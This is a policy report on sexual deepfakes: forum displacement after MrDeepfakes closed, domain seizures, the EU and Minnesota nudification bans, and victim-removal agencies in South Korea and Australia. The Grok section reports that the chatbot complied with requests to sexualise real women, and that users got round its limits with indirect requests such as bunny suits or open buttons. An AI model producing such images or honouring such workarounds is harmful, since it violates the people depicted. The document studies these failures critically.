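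The timing fits the closure poorly on all three forums. Posting on Website A began to rise above its estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, while MrDeepfakes was still running. Rerunning the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, when a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act fell, gave almost the same gap (763 posts a week). The closure cannot have started the rise, but users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

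4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Its boards took until about 19 May to return to their earlier trend, so part of the gap may exist only because people who wanted fakes came back sooner than others. On Website B, "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month, which is late for a reaction to a closure in early May. That tag also covers AI pictures in general, and users choose their own tags.

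Image generators also got better and easier to use during 2025. That would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in "Vintage", so a comparison with ordinary pornography cannot separate this growth from the effect of a closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that they cannot rule out other influences, but they still interpret the size and persistence of the gaps as evidence of a causal effect. A safer conclusion is that the vote and the closure did not produce a lasting fall in activity on any of these forums, which is still bad news for anyone who hoped they would deter people.

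### Displacement or growth

The paper describes the result mainly as displacement, but the study counted posts and did not follow people from one site to another. Nobody knows how many of Website A's new contributors had used MrDeepfakes.

The study's totals also leave out the material that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. A rough comparison suggests that the overall supply of new material did not fall. MrDeepfakes had gained about 140 videos a week on average between its opening and November 2023, while Website A alone gained 737 posts a week above its estimate. Many of those posts were probably still pictures, which take less work than a commissioned video. MrDeepfakes had drawn 1.5 billion views, and the study did not measure views elsewhere, so the total audience could have shrunk while the number of posts grew.

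Because the vote and the closure came a week apart, the study cannot separate their effects. It ended almost eight months before the Act's removal duty took effect, so it tests only the threat of prosecution. It found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites during the study, although Website B publishes a list of over 700 models, publishers and sites that have asked it not to host their material. The three forums are also a small part of the trade, some of which happens in private Telegram and Discord groups.

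None of the figures measures harm to the people shown. An actress may be better off if her fakes move from a famous site to an obscure one, while a woman whose coworker posts her photo on 4chan's request board is not, yet each case adds one post to the count.

### What a closure can still achieve

MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, and in 2024 was among the world's 10,000 most popular websites. Website A shows its deepfake section only to people with an account. Someone who searches for an actress out of curiosity is therefore less likely to end up watching a fake of her, even if determined users register elsewhere.

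The closure also took the site's archive of videos offline, so none of the 3,800 people shown had to find and report the videos of themselves there. Over 90% of the videos carried the name of the person shown, and half had at least 14,300 views. The closure could not remove copies saved elsewhere, and the site had sold downloads for $2 to $32.

Sellers also lost the site's "verified" badge, which 488 users had earned by posting at least three videos there and proving that they made their own work. Buyers elsewhere have less reason to trust a stranger with money, at least until another market builds the same kind of reputation. But not everyone needs such a market, because people on 4chan often fulfill requests for free.

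Earlier bans give some idea of how long such setbacks last. MrDeepfakes had relatively little activity in its first few years and grew quickly only from 2021, when general interest in sexual deepfakes rose. Reddit's ban may have slowed the community for three years, or the software may not yet have been good enough to attract many people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe another case, in which two large American sites for sex advertising closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly within months, and that the closures had no apparent effect on violence against women. Studies of extremist forums have more mixed results, and some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them.

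### Pressure on hosting and payment companies

If the notice on MrDeepfakes was truthful, losing one supplier helped end the site. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including search engines, advertising networks, payment processors and the "critical service providers" that keep a site online. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to the major search engines and payment platforms asking them to do more, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Tech Companies* (2025).

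Some sites have prepared for the loss of a supplier. Website A uses several addresses registered through different companies, and it rotates the services that direct visitors to its servers. Its records point to Belize. If a single company cut it off, the interruption would probably be short.

Payment companies have only partial control over such sites. MrDeepfakes sold its own tokens only for cryptocurrency, which card companies do not control. But 35% of its video descriptions linked to other sites, and about half of those links led to payment or subscription services, including PayPal and Patreon. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also turned to cryptocurrency when its card payments stopped in May 2025.

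Civitai also had its own market, where users offered rewards for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) identifies 321 requests there for deepfakes, of which 289 were for deepfakes of women. Only 24 were openly for adult content, but a model that reproduces a woman's face can later be used to make sexual images.

In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, just after MrDeepfakes closed. On 4chan they found 156 LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image model to reproduce a particular subject, for 141 female celebrities. Training one can take as few as 20 pictures. Users shared files through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. Many knew about the new laws but were unconcerned.

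The teaching that MrDeepfakes used to offer had also continued. Medeiros and colleagues linked 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator to "educators", members who write guides and solve other people's technical problems. They think these members are a good target for intervention because software can identify them at scale. They also conclude that Civitai's ban on models of real people had a measurable effect, so a hosting company can make a difference on its own site even if users copy the banned models elsewhere.

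Sites that make fakes are easy to replace. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced ten closures and a $100,000 penalty for one operator. Researchers writing for USENIX, a computing association, had looked at twenty such sites in August 2024. Most paid commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers, and some let others build new sites on their software.

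### Domain seizures in 2026

In June 2026, the United States seized the web addresses CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first such seizure under the new Take It Down Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

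French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, with four million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The site's landing page described its contents as altered photos of well-known people. A federal judge found probable cause to believe that the addresses were being used to break the Act. The disclaimer did not prevent the seizure, though the judge was deciding only on a warrant and did not rule on whether a disclaimer is a defence.

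Seizing a site's web address sends visitors to a police notice but does not delete the files. If the owner still has them, he can put them online again under another name. Arresting him and seizing his money make that harder, but no one has reported that either happened when MrDeepfakes closed.

In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more sites under a 2023 New York law. The sites showed about 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Bragg's office called it the largest seizure of such sites in history, but that can be true only of the number of sites, because CFake had shown more than ten times as many people. Bragg told victims that his office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. In October, French and American authorities arrested two brothers and closed sites that sold stolen private images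 of more than 17,000 women, according to CNA's *Platform that sold stolen sexual images of women and girls shut* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a study of where these sites' users went, and it may be too early for one. Some sexualised fakes are moving to places that a seizure cannot reach. Cole describes slightly altered pictures of famous women that were spreading on X in August 2026, often showing them in more revealing clothes than they had worn. The Take It Down Act probably does not cover most of these pictures, and prosecutors are unlikely to seize X's web address over them.

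## Grok on X: limiting the tools that make the images

Closing MrDeepfakes left its users free to make and post fakes elsewhere, so governments have also tried to restrict the tools. The most conspicuous case involved Grok, a chatbot made by a mainstream company, Elon Musk's xAI. X users can bring Grok into a public conversation by mentioning it in a post. In late December 2025, X let them ask it to alter photographs, and within days many were asking it to undress women. Grok posted the results in the same conversation under its own name.

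Viewers could see that a chatbot had made these images, so nobody needed to detect them. But the harm came from people sharing and viewing them, as the Oversight Board had said of the nudes on Instagram.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how Grok on X differed from earlier tools. Someone who wanted a sexual fake used to find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, one public reply did all of that, and the photo was often already there. One company also controlled every step and could have refused at any of them.

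### Three million images in eleven days

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the feature for editing photographs with Grok. |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits the feature to paying users. |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X. |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people in photographs. |
| 22 January | Two estimates of the number of images appear. |

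The dates of X's changes come from Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users typically asked Grok to "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

The best-known estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the calculation. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million in total. The same method gave about 23,000 images that appeared to show children.

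With a sample of 20,000, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is proportionally less certain, because it rests on about 100 pictures in the sample, and chance could shift it by about 4,500. Classification mistakes could matter more than these sampling errors. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the 3 million may include images people made from pictures of themselves.

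The New York Times separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). This is fairly close to CCDH's figure of almost 2 million for women alone.

### What Grok still made after the limits

Restricting the feature to subscribers meant fewer people could use it, but subscribers could still undress anyone in a photograph. On 14 January, X went further and said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes and would block the feature where it was illegal. These limits applied to X, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in photographs a week later.

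The Delft University of Technology study by Fontana and colleagues is the best evidence of what happened on X afterwards. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten X accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had apparently complied. A human annotator checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images.

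In 57 of those cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving them out gives a rate of 2.94%. The annotator rejected 42% of what the software had flagged, which shows how much such a tool can overcount, though CCDH used a different tool for a different task.

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | Single images | Conversations in which Grok made an image |
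| What counted | Any sexualised image, with or without consent | A request to sexualise a real person, which Grok carried out |
| Result | 65% | About 3% |

The 65% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups counted different things, but the gap is so wide that the share of sexualised images probably did drop a good deal. The limits may have caused the drop, or many users may have tired of the joke. Neither study measured Grok's output before the feature began, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a continuous count.

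The share also doesn't show how many sexualised pictures of real people Grok made. In early January, Grok made about 420,000 images a day. If that had fallen 90% by March, 3% of what was left would still be over 1,200 such pictures a day. These pictures appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share passed 6%.

Users found ways around the limits. They asked for swimwear, the request that had made the feature notorious, in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases. Instead, they asked Grok to open two buttons on a shirt, make a dress transparent or put the woman in a bunny suit. Some attached a photo of a costume and told Grok to transfer it. A filter that looks for forbidden words would miss many of these requests, because they are sexual only when the words and pictures are taken together. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to examine the whole conversation.

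They also found that nine users accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases of abuse, and 170 repeat requesters for 56.2%. Suspending the nine would have taken little effort and might have prevented a fifth of the cases, unless they came back under new names.

Most of the people targeted were women. The model classified 22.7% of those targeted as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model chose the right category, such as celebrity or private person, only 52% of the time. The study had no way to contact any of them. It measured how many pictures Grok made, which is the closest anyone has come to testing these limits, but it did not measure whether the women were harmed less.

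### Investigations still open in December

Ofcom acted quickly at first. It opened its case on 12 January, and on 15 January it called X's changes of the previous day a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 3 February it concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

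*Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom can therefore examine what appears on X more easily than what people make in private with a chatbot. The British government is preparing legislation to bring chatbots within the rules, according to Digital Watch.

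Ofcom tested X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. By October it had narrowed its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography, and that Ofcom would now concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. The fault was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case against X. Ofcom can fine a company and can also ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access.

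The European Commission opened its own case in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the case as a test that was still undecided on 3 December. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok, even if X argues that it belongs to a different company, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

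The Commission had fined X 120 million euros in late 2025 for other breaches, including the design of its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X is asking an EU court to annul that fine, with the US government's support. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, the breaches also included refusing researchers access to public data, which may be why the Delft group had to collect its sample through ten accounts of its own.

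Several countries temporarily banned Grok in January. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. In July, xAI faced a class action in the United States over Grok and child abuse images. These cases were also unfinished in early December, and no regulator or court had announced a penalty over the images, eleven months after Grok made them.

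### Marking and banning in the same EU law

The EU's AI Act now contains both approaches to synthetic images. Article 50 sets marking and labelling duties, and Article 5 bans systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

The marking duty falls on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. The labelling duty falls on deployers, the people and organisations that use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers do not have to label what they published before the duty began, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

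*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, added the ban to the European Union's AI Act. The regulation also amended the Act to simplify it and delay some of its deadlines.

| | Article 50 | The new ban in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Let people know that an item is artificial | Stop systems from making the item |
| Does the consent of the person shown matter? | No | Yes, explicit consent takes the image outside the ban |
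| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| A clearly labelled nude of a real woman who did not agree | Complies | Prohibited |

If Article 50 had applied in January, X could have met its marking duty by embedding a signal in each of the 3 million images without stopping Grok from generating images that undress people.

The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read the law, describe two ways a provider can break the ban. A company breaks it by releasing a system intended to make non-consensual intimate images, such as a typical nudify site. A company with a general-purpose system, such as Grok, breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Suggested safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. They have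 to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

The recitals don't put a number on "sufficiently". A regulator would have to decide whether safeguards are sufficient if the system still complies in 3% of its image conversations, and how hard a user must work to get round them before the company stops being responsible. Outsiders can use studies like the one from Delft under this test, because the company must be able to show that its safeguards work.

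The ban would not have covered many of the Grok pictures. It applies to realistic depictions of sexual activity or of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate part shows. It therefore doesn't cover pictures of a woman in a bikini, the original craze on X, or pictures showing a bunny suit or two open buttons. In the Delft sample, 42.2% of cases involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and some of those would presumably have left the intimate parts covered.

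The recitals are clearer on crude fakes. "Realistic" means that the person looks credible, even if the body doesn't match her real one or the scene is implausible. The recitals exclude cartoons and physically impossible bodies. A glossy fake could count even if the body is plainly someone else's.

The ban is aimed at suppliers, and deployers break it only if they use a system to make such images. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a man who digitally undresses a former partner in a photo on his own account is probably outside this part of the law and subject to national criminal law instead.

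Companies that intentionally offer intimate images, for example to adult performers, must have a way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This partly addresses a concern that Semenzin, a critic of the draft, raised in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. She wanted whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove its absence. The rule requires the company to prove consent, but it does not settle who has the burden of proof in a case against an individual.

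Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce the DSA. Her point is strong for X, because the Commission could already have penalised the company for ignoring Grok in its risk reports. It is weaker for nudify sites, because the DSA's risk duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and no such site is near that size.

### xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota

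Minnesota's ban, the first of its kind in a US state, took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* by AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. Like the EU's ban, it would not cover a picture of someone in a bikini.

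xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota's Ban on 'Nudification' Violates the First Amendment*, quotes its description of the law as an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". These are two legal objections. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of what the speech shows, and American courts usually strike such a law down unless it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose. A law is overbroad if it forbids a lot of lawful speech along with the unlawful. On the second point, xAI says that the Minnesota ban reaches pictures that need not be sexual or even suggestive, as Coleman (2026), in *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, explains.

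A ban on an image tool could block satire because it takes effect before anyone knows what a picture is for. A satirist might want a naked emperor with a politician's face, but with half a million dollars at stake, a company will probably block anything that resembles a nude. The Take It Down Act avoids part of this problem because it punishes people for publishing particular images and makes an exception for matters of public concern.

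Minnesota can reply that the tool does its harm before a law against publishing the images can help. A woman whose picture a chatbot posts under her own photograph has already lost control of it by the time she finds out. The state also argues that its law is constitutional and that xAI lacks standing because it has not shown an injury that would entitle it to sue.

The court has not ruled on the free speech question. On 31 July it refused to suspend the law immediately, noting that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September it refused to block the law while the case continues, again mainly because of the delay, and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day. Minnesota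 can enforce the law in the meantime, but a court could still strike it down.

The British government also planned a ban on nudification tools by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web.

### Whether people stopped using nudify sites

Grok was a general chatbot that people misused, whereas nudify sites are made to undress people in images. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU on the day its ban took effect. The finding comes from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for Green members of the European Parliament. The only site that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

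One day is too short to judge any law, and some of these sites may close once a regulator acts. But the traffic figures provide no evidence that earlier measures had reduced demand. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026. A year earlier, the ten sites in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* had drawn more than 10 million in a month. The two lists and the ways of estimating traffic may differ, so these figures don't establish that use nearly quadrupled. Visits also don't measure how many images were made, since one visitor may make none and another twenty.

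Just over 6 million of the 38 million visits, about a sixth, came from the EU. Even if every European country blocked all ten sites perfectly, the sites would keep most of their traffic, and the people in the photographs can live anywhere.

Blocking nudify services in a single country has had mixed results. On 1 October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind ClothOff, a well-known nudify site, to stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). That month, ClothOff's main address received 1.98 million visits worldwide, more than twice its monthly average earlier in the year. In Australia, by contrast, an official warning led a British-based provider to withdraw three of the most widely used services, which had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians,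 according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The provider could still offer them elsewhere.

App stores and advertising platforms can cut nudify tools off from customers without having to find the operators. Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and is suing a company that advertised such a tool on its platforms. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, calls these efforts basic and cites research by Indicator that found the problem was still widespread. On 2 December the European Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep nudify tools off their services. The Commission has so far only asked for information, but the requests could matter more than the ban if they lead the companies to act, because three companies are easier to supervise than a changing list of sites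 registered in tax havens.

### Models that anyone can download

The operator of a chatbot or website can refuse a request, but an open model is a file that people can download and run on their own computers, where nobody else sees what they ask for. Removing the file from one site doesn't affect copies that people already have, and others can quickly upload it again, as happened when models banned from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face.

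AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited Spaces, the small web apps through which people run models on Hugging Face's servers. The Next Web reports that only 3% of the Spaces it checked moderated their output, although Hugging Face's rules ban non-consensual sexual imagery. The lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said that people were actually using the apps to make such images. Hugging Face could filter what the apps produce or remove them, because they run on its servers. Misuse is harder to stop once someone has downloaded a model, because Hugging Face can no longer do either.

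The EU's legislators knew about this difficulty. The recitals say that a provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and its "release and distribution strategy", such as an open-source release. They also tell regulators to consider ways to bypass the safeguards without "significant technical modification". A developer who trains a model to refuse to make nudes may therefore have complied even if somebody later trains the refusals out of it. Whoever then distributes the altered model for making nudes of real people would be the one breaking the ban, though it may not be possible to identify them.

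Holding developers responsible for everything people later do with their models might end open releases, and it would not affect models already in circulation. The recitals state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images.

Limits on chatbots are still worthwhile even though people can download image models and run them at home. Running one takes a suitable computer, some technical skill and the decision to look for one. Grok's users needed none of these in January, and Grok generated the first 3 million images in eleven days.

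## South Korea and Australia: public agencies that remove images for victims

These limits don't remove pictures that are already online. In most of the cases so far, the person shown had to find each copy, pick a category on a form and check whether the platform had done anything. South Korea and Australia have given part of this work to public officials. Both countries publish figures on the officials' workload, but far less on how the victims are doing.

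### How the Korean centre works

South Korea opened its service in April 2018, after a surge in secret filming. English-language reports often call it the Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, though its official name since 2025 has been the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response. *Placing Survivors First* (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025), a study for the United Nations Development Programme, describes how the center handles cases. The victim reports by phone or online, and staff search for the image, continuing to monitor if they find no copies. When they find copies, they ask the sites to delete them, ask the communications regulator to block access from inside Korea, or refer a site to the police. They then send the victim a report of the results.

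Much of the searching depends on software that compares the colour, motion, scene patterns and other features of the victim's material with those of material circulating on illegal adult sites, so it can recognise resized or watermarked copies. Staff also send copyright notices, the method that worked on X in 2024.

The centre counsels people by phone and online but not in person. It refers them to local counselling centres and other bodies for medical, legal and police matters, and since 2025 it has had regional centres in all 17 provinces and cities. The law limits which images the centre may deal with, so it can't help everyone. A live streamer who says she was forced to perform will struggle to get help without a supporting police report, because officials tend to presume that such footage was voluntary.

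| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims helped | 4,973 | 10,305 | 10,637 |
| Deletion cases | 158,760 | 300,237 | 318,020 |
| Staff | 67 | 39 | 41 |
| Budget (million won) | 2,115 | 3,475 | 4,359 |

The 2025 figures for victims and deletions come from Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*, and the rest from Hwang and colleagues. The centre handled about 30 deletion cases per victim in 2025, which gives some idea of how much work victims would otherwise have had to do themselves. It had 67 staff in 2020, when it helped fewer than half as many people, but 50 of them were on temporary contracts. In August 2025 it had 41 staff, of whom only four were temporary.

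Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 77.6% of the victims. The number aged 19 or younger rose from 111 in 2018 to 3,052, according to Jung (2026) in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*.

The centre classed 9.2% of the harm it recorded in 2025 as "synthesis/editing", its category for deepfakes and other altered images. The share of victims affected was higher, because victims reported 1.7 kinds of harm each on average. If the centre counted each person once, the 1,616 synthesis/editing cases represent about 15% of its clients. All but 35 of the victims in these cases were women. The largest category, at 27.7%, was anxiety that an image might get out, and in those cases there may be nothing yet to delete.

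### After the Telegram cases of 2024

*경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a report for a foundation in Gyeonggi Province, traces how sexual deepfakes became a national scandal. A case at Seoul National University came to light in the first half of 2024. Another followed at Inha University in August, and then there were reports that primary and secondary school pupils were making deepfakes of their classmates. Much of the sharing took place in Telegram groups.

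The centre's synthesis cases rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024. *Digital sex crime victims surpass 10,000 in Korea, majority in teens, 20s* (Choi, 2025) attributes the centre's record year mainly to the surge in deepfakes. Some of the increase may have come from people who learned about the centre from the news.

Parliament changed the law that autumn, and the following year the centre got its present name, its own legal basis and 25% more money, but only two more staff. It has relied on automation to make up for this. Its AI system collects posts around the clock using about 220 keywords, assesses the text and images together, and prepares removal requests for staff to approve. According to *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung, 2026), each worker now handles 202.1 cases a day, up from 20.8 in 2025. Between April and September 2026 the system processed 96,210 cases,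 more than twice the total for all of 2025.

Those figures are for suspected child sexual exploitation material, which the centre may pursue without waiting for a victim to report it. When the victim is an adult, staff usually need her request and her image before they act. The software also blurs pictures until a worker needs to see them, which helps because burnout is a recognised problem in the office. One head of the deletion team removed 18,760 videos in a year and got up at 2 a.m. for emergencies, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes*.

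### Sites that ignore the requests

Not all of the centre's 318,020 deletion cases ended in deletion. Jung reports that sites left 28.5% of the centre's removal requests unfulfilled in 2025. If that rate applies to all the deletion cases, sites ignored or refused about 90,000 requests.

Faster requests won't fix this, because just over half of the deletion work concerned illegal sites, and at least 95.5% of the sites whose servers the centre could locate were abroad, 70.8% of them in the United States. The sites' owners may live elsewhere. The regulator can block a foreign site in Korea, but people in other countries can still see the picture, as can Koreans who know how to get round the block.

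Foreign allies can sometimes do more. When the centre found that a Canadian company had registered the web address of an illegal adult site, it asked the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for help, and about 17,000 images were removed. Hwang and colleagues count 10,302 deletions through international cooperation in 2024. They add that pictures of adults are harder to remove than pictures of children, which are covered by established international arrangements.

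### Money for detection and money for support

The centre's 2025 budget is about 410,000 won (roughly US$290) per victim. It covers staff, searches, training and publicity, but not the counsellors and lawyers the centre refers people to.

This spending is hard to compare with what the state spends on detection, because in Korea the two overlap. The centre itself uses detection software, including a system for identifying deepfakes, and the budget figure Hwang and colleagues give doesn't separate software from salaries. The ministries responsible for gender equality and for science develop the technology together. Hwang and colleagues say that the technology needs more money and expertise than the gender ministry or the centre can supply alone, and that the joint work has focused on building systems, with little provision for maintaining and improving them.

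The kind of detection funded probably matters more to victims than the total spent. The centre has to find copies of a picture, but it would ask a site to delete them whether or not they were synthetic.

Other victim services look short of money. In a statement protesting against government policy, the national network of support centres for sexually exploited children says that 51 counsellors at 17 centres looked after 1,226 children in 2025, or about 24 each. It also says that the centres depend on projects they must reapply for every three years. The network is campaigning for more staff, so it has reason to stress the shortage.

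### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia's eSafety Commissioner is a regulator that also helps victims. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an intimate image to remove it within 24 hours. The Act covers altered images, so a complainant doesn't have to show whether her image is real.

In practice, eSafety usually asks platforms to remove images and rarely orders them to. Platforms that know an order could follow have good reason to agree. A document that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law shows 6,279 complaints about intimate images in the year to June 2025 and 3,930 in the following six months. eSafety issued one formal removal notice in that first year. It has issued 22 since 2021–22, while receiving 32,133 complaints.

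Informal requests are faster, but their legal position is uncertain. After eSafety alerted X to a post that fell below the legal threshold for adult cyber abuse, a tribunal decided in February 2025 that the alert was in effect a formal removal notice, which the person who wrote the post could challenge. The Commissioner appealed, according to the eSafety (2025) annual report. Informal requests about adult abuse then fell from 219 in a year to five in six months. Requests about intimate images became more frequent, with 574 in those six months compared with 775 in the whole previous year.

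In November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a wider law that requires internet companies to act against harmful content before anyone complains, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Reuters, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). The law also lets the Commissioner issue removal and blocking notices against apps and sites that mainly make fake nudes (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*). The government had said that the complaints scheme for intimate images would stay (*Digital duty of care for Australia*, 2026).

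### What the 98% counts

In June 2025 eSafety (2025) reported a success rate of "up to 98 per cent" in removing image-based abuse. By July 2026 it had dropped the "up to" and gave the rate as 98%. It isn't clear which cases the percentage covers, but it can't cover all complaints.

Nearly half the complaints in 2024–25 (2,852) were about sexual extortion in which someone had threatened to share an image. eSafety points out that nobody can remove an image that hasn't been posted. Only 472 complaints were categorised as "posted online". The removal rate presumably describes the cases in which eSafety requested a removal.

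Even the number of requests is uncertain. The annual report gives 422 informal requests about intimate images for 2024–25, while the freedom of information document gives 775, perhaps because they count different things. If 98% of these requests succeeded, eSafety got images removed in between 7% and 12% of the complaints it received. Most of the other complaints were not failures. For example, some complainants needed advice about a blackmailer, and others had already persuaded the platform to remove the images. But a woman who reads the 98% figure before complaining could easily mistake it for her own chance of success.

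The complaint tables don't record how long removals took either. The 24-hour limit applies to formal notices, so it rarely comes into force.

Only 52 complaints that year, or 0.9%, were about digitally altered intimate images. Some complaints about fakes may be recorded under other headings, such as extortion, and many people don't know whom to ask. In a survey of 1,920 people in April 2025, 38% recognised eSafety when interviewers described it.

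### The penalty against Anthony Rotondo

eSafety can take people who refuse to cooperate to court. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, plus eSafety's legal costs, for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes. It was the first Australian case of its kind. Rotondo had dismissed a removal notice, saying he didn't live in Australia, and the court had already fined him for contempt after he disobeyed its orders.

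The case took almost two years, and MrDeepfakes closed four months before it ended. The penalty goes to the government, so the women would have to bring their own claims to receive any money. The court's earlier orders and the public finding that the man had broken the law probably helped them more. Other people who post such images now know that the regulator will pursue someone abroad if it can identify them.

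### The British helpline

The Revenge Porn Helpline, which the charity SWGfL runs for adults in the UK, has no power to order removals. In 2025 it reported 20,841 images for removal for people who first came to it that year and 4,165 for earlier clients (Mortimer, *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*). Its removal rate is more than 94%, so up to 1,500 of those images may still be online.

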